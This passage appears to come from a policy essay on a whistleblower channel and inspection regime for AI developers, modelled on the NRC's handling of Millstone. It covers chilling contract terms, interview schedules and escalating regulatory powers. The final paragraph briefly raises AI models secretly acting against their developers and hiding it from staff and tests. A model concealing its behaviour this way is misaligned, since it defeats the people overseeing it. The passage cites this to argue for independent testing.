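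The regulator could misread the internal counts. The new terms punish only outside disclosure, so employees have kept talking to their managers and stopped calling the regulator. The number of internal concerns for each outside one rose from 3 in year 1 to 16 in year 2. The NRC took a rise in this ratio at Millstone as a good sign, and the regulator here might conclude that workers had come to trust their managers.

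A more useful check is to track how many employees go to the regulator after the company rejects their concerns. Suppose D rejected ten internal concerns in each year. Six of the employees who raised them went to the regulator in year 1, but only one did in year 2. If D's answers are no more convincing than before, something else must be keeping people from appealing.

The regulator could also have caught the problem before any count changed by requiring developers to submit new confidentiality, severance and equity terms. A lawyer could read four contracts in a morning. Scheduled interviews would also have caught it if inspectors had asked staff how they thought calling would affect their shares. If a third of D's staff expected to lose their equity, 12 random interviews would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing all of them.

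Once the regulator knows the cause, it can order the companies to move the exception to the first page and explain it to everyone. If outside concerns stay at one per company after that, the contracts were probably not the only problem.

### Interviews on a schedule

An AI regulator should interview people at every developer at least once a year, regardless of how many concerns have been raised. It should return sooner if the number of concerns rises or falls sharply, contracts change, several safety staff leave, or an incident occurs that employees had predicted.

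Safety audits of this kind have a precedent outside the NRC. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which proposes an AI safety treaty, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture by visiting nuclear facilities and reviewing their documents and procedures. The assessments also cover employees' attitudes to safety, their understanding of the risks, and how the organization communicates and allocates resources. The paper reports that researchers want such audits to become common practice at AI developers.

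In small teams, inspectors should talk to everyone, because a sample can easily miss one or two frightened people. For a team of eight, this is hardly more work. It also hides who has already complained, because everyone has spent an hour with an inspector.

People who have recently left can speak candidly only if their severance agreements allow it, which is another reason for the regulator to read those agreements.

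### What the regulator can demand

The NRC could make Northeast Utilities accept an overseer at Millstone because the company needed permission to restart its reactors. No US agency has comparable power over an AI model. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary review before release and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

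Lawmakers have proposed stronger tools. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of frontier models. The draft Great American AI Act would require audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett. The maximum fine would total $365 million over a year, less than 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Lau and colleagues also report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

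The power to halt AI training may not help when employees are afraid to speak up. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Wiblin criticized a leaked draft bill that he said Anthropic had been circulating. By his account, the government could stop a training run only by convincing a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and explaining specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe. Nobody could show when employees' fear of speaking up would lead to one. He said any order would also expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Northeast Utilities waited almost 20 months between the NRC's order and permission to restart Unit 3. A halt that long would have taken 14 consecutive orders under the leaked terms.

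An AI regulator would do better with a series of smaller powers that don't depend on proving an imminent catastrophe.

| Situation | What the regulator could demand |
|---|---|
| An unexplained change in the counts | Internal figures, headcounts and contract terms |
| Interviews suggest that people are afraid | An independent assessment of the departments concerned |
| The regulator confirms a chilled environment | A public plan with deadlines, which the company shares with its staff |
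| The company misses its deadlines or the plan fails | A binding order with daily fines |
| Repeated failure, or retaliation during the repair | An independent overseer, whose approval the company needs before its next major release |

The NRC can't fine a company merely for having a chilled workplace. The binding order would fill that gap, but the law would have to make it a violation to ignore a confirmed finding. The last step would give the company a reason to cooperate, much as the idle reactors did at Millstone, but it is also the step companies would fight hardest.

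Today's embedded assessors would need different terms to investigate whether employees are afraid to raise concerns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo, which has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. But an overseer doing this kind of investigation has to be able to report what employees say, because there may be no other evidence.

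Companies also choose their own assessors, which concerns experts who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Northeast Utilities nominated its own overseer too, but the NRC had to approve it. Reuters also reported that one measure under discussion to protect trade secrets was to have company employees watch the embedded teams work. This might be acceptable while an assessor tests a model, but it would prevent interviews from being confidential.

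### Leaks and personal grievances

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that executives fear such a channel would make their companies unmanageable or give staff an excuse to release trade secrets. But a secure channel should reduce leaks, because it gives staff an alternative to contacting a journalist. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, the employees behind the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter agreed that once there was an anonymous process for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization, they would use it.

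The channel would create a new risk, because a file that lists the weaknesses of every major AI developer would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Leaving the evidence at the companies would limit the damage from a theft, but the reports would still be worth stealing.

Some reports will come from people with a grudge. For example, a researcher may report an open server only after missing a promotion. Staff should still check the server, because his motive doesn't affect whether it is open. They should also tell him clearly if his complaint is really about the promotion. The volume of reports should be manageable. Five developers with 14 concerns each would produce 70 a year, about a quarter of the number the NRC received in 2024.

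### What it would cost

As LawAI argues, a law that only requires companies not to retaliate against whistleblowers costs them very little. This channel would also involve inspections, interviews and paperwork. Interviewing 50 people at each of four developers for an hour a year would take a trivial 200 hours of employees' time. The regulator's salaries would cost more, especially if it competed with AI companies for staff.

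Delay would be the larger cost. If Maya's concern holds up a release by two weeks, her company could lose customers to a rival. Some delay is unavoidable because the channel is partly meant to stop managers from postponing a repair to meet a release date. The regulator can limit delays by answering quickly and asking for a halt only when the hazard justifies one.

### Capture and false assurance

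The people who run the channel may come to serve the industry or the White House. The White House is already pressuring the NRC in this way, and ProPublica reports that it is doing so partly because it wants more electricity for AI. An AI regulator would have fewer experts to draw on than the NRC and would have to resist richer companies.

Congress could write the yearly interviews into law so that a new director couldn't quietly cancel them. An inspector general could audit closed cases. Workers should also have another place to report concerns, ideally under a different government. The EU's tool already gives US workers one, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* urges other countries to follow its example. These protections wouldn't stop a determined administration from interfering, but they would make interference easier to see.

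A working channel could also make people too confident. A company might announce that the regulator had received only one concern about it all year, and investors might take that as proof of safety. The regulator should publish how many people it interviewed and what share said they would use the channel, so that readers can judge whether a low count reflects few concerns or a reluctance to report them.

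Employees who aren't afraid to raise concerns can still report only what they notice. Apollo's work at OpenAI includes checking whether models could secretly act against their developers' intentions. If a model hid its behaviour well enough, staff would see a normal test and have nothing to report, so regulators would still have to test the models themselves.
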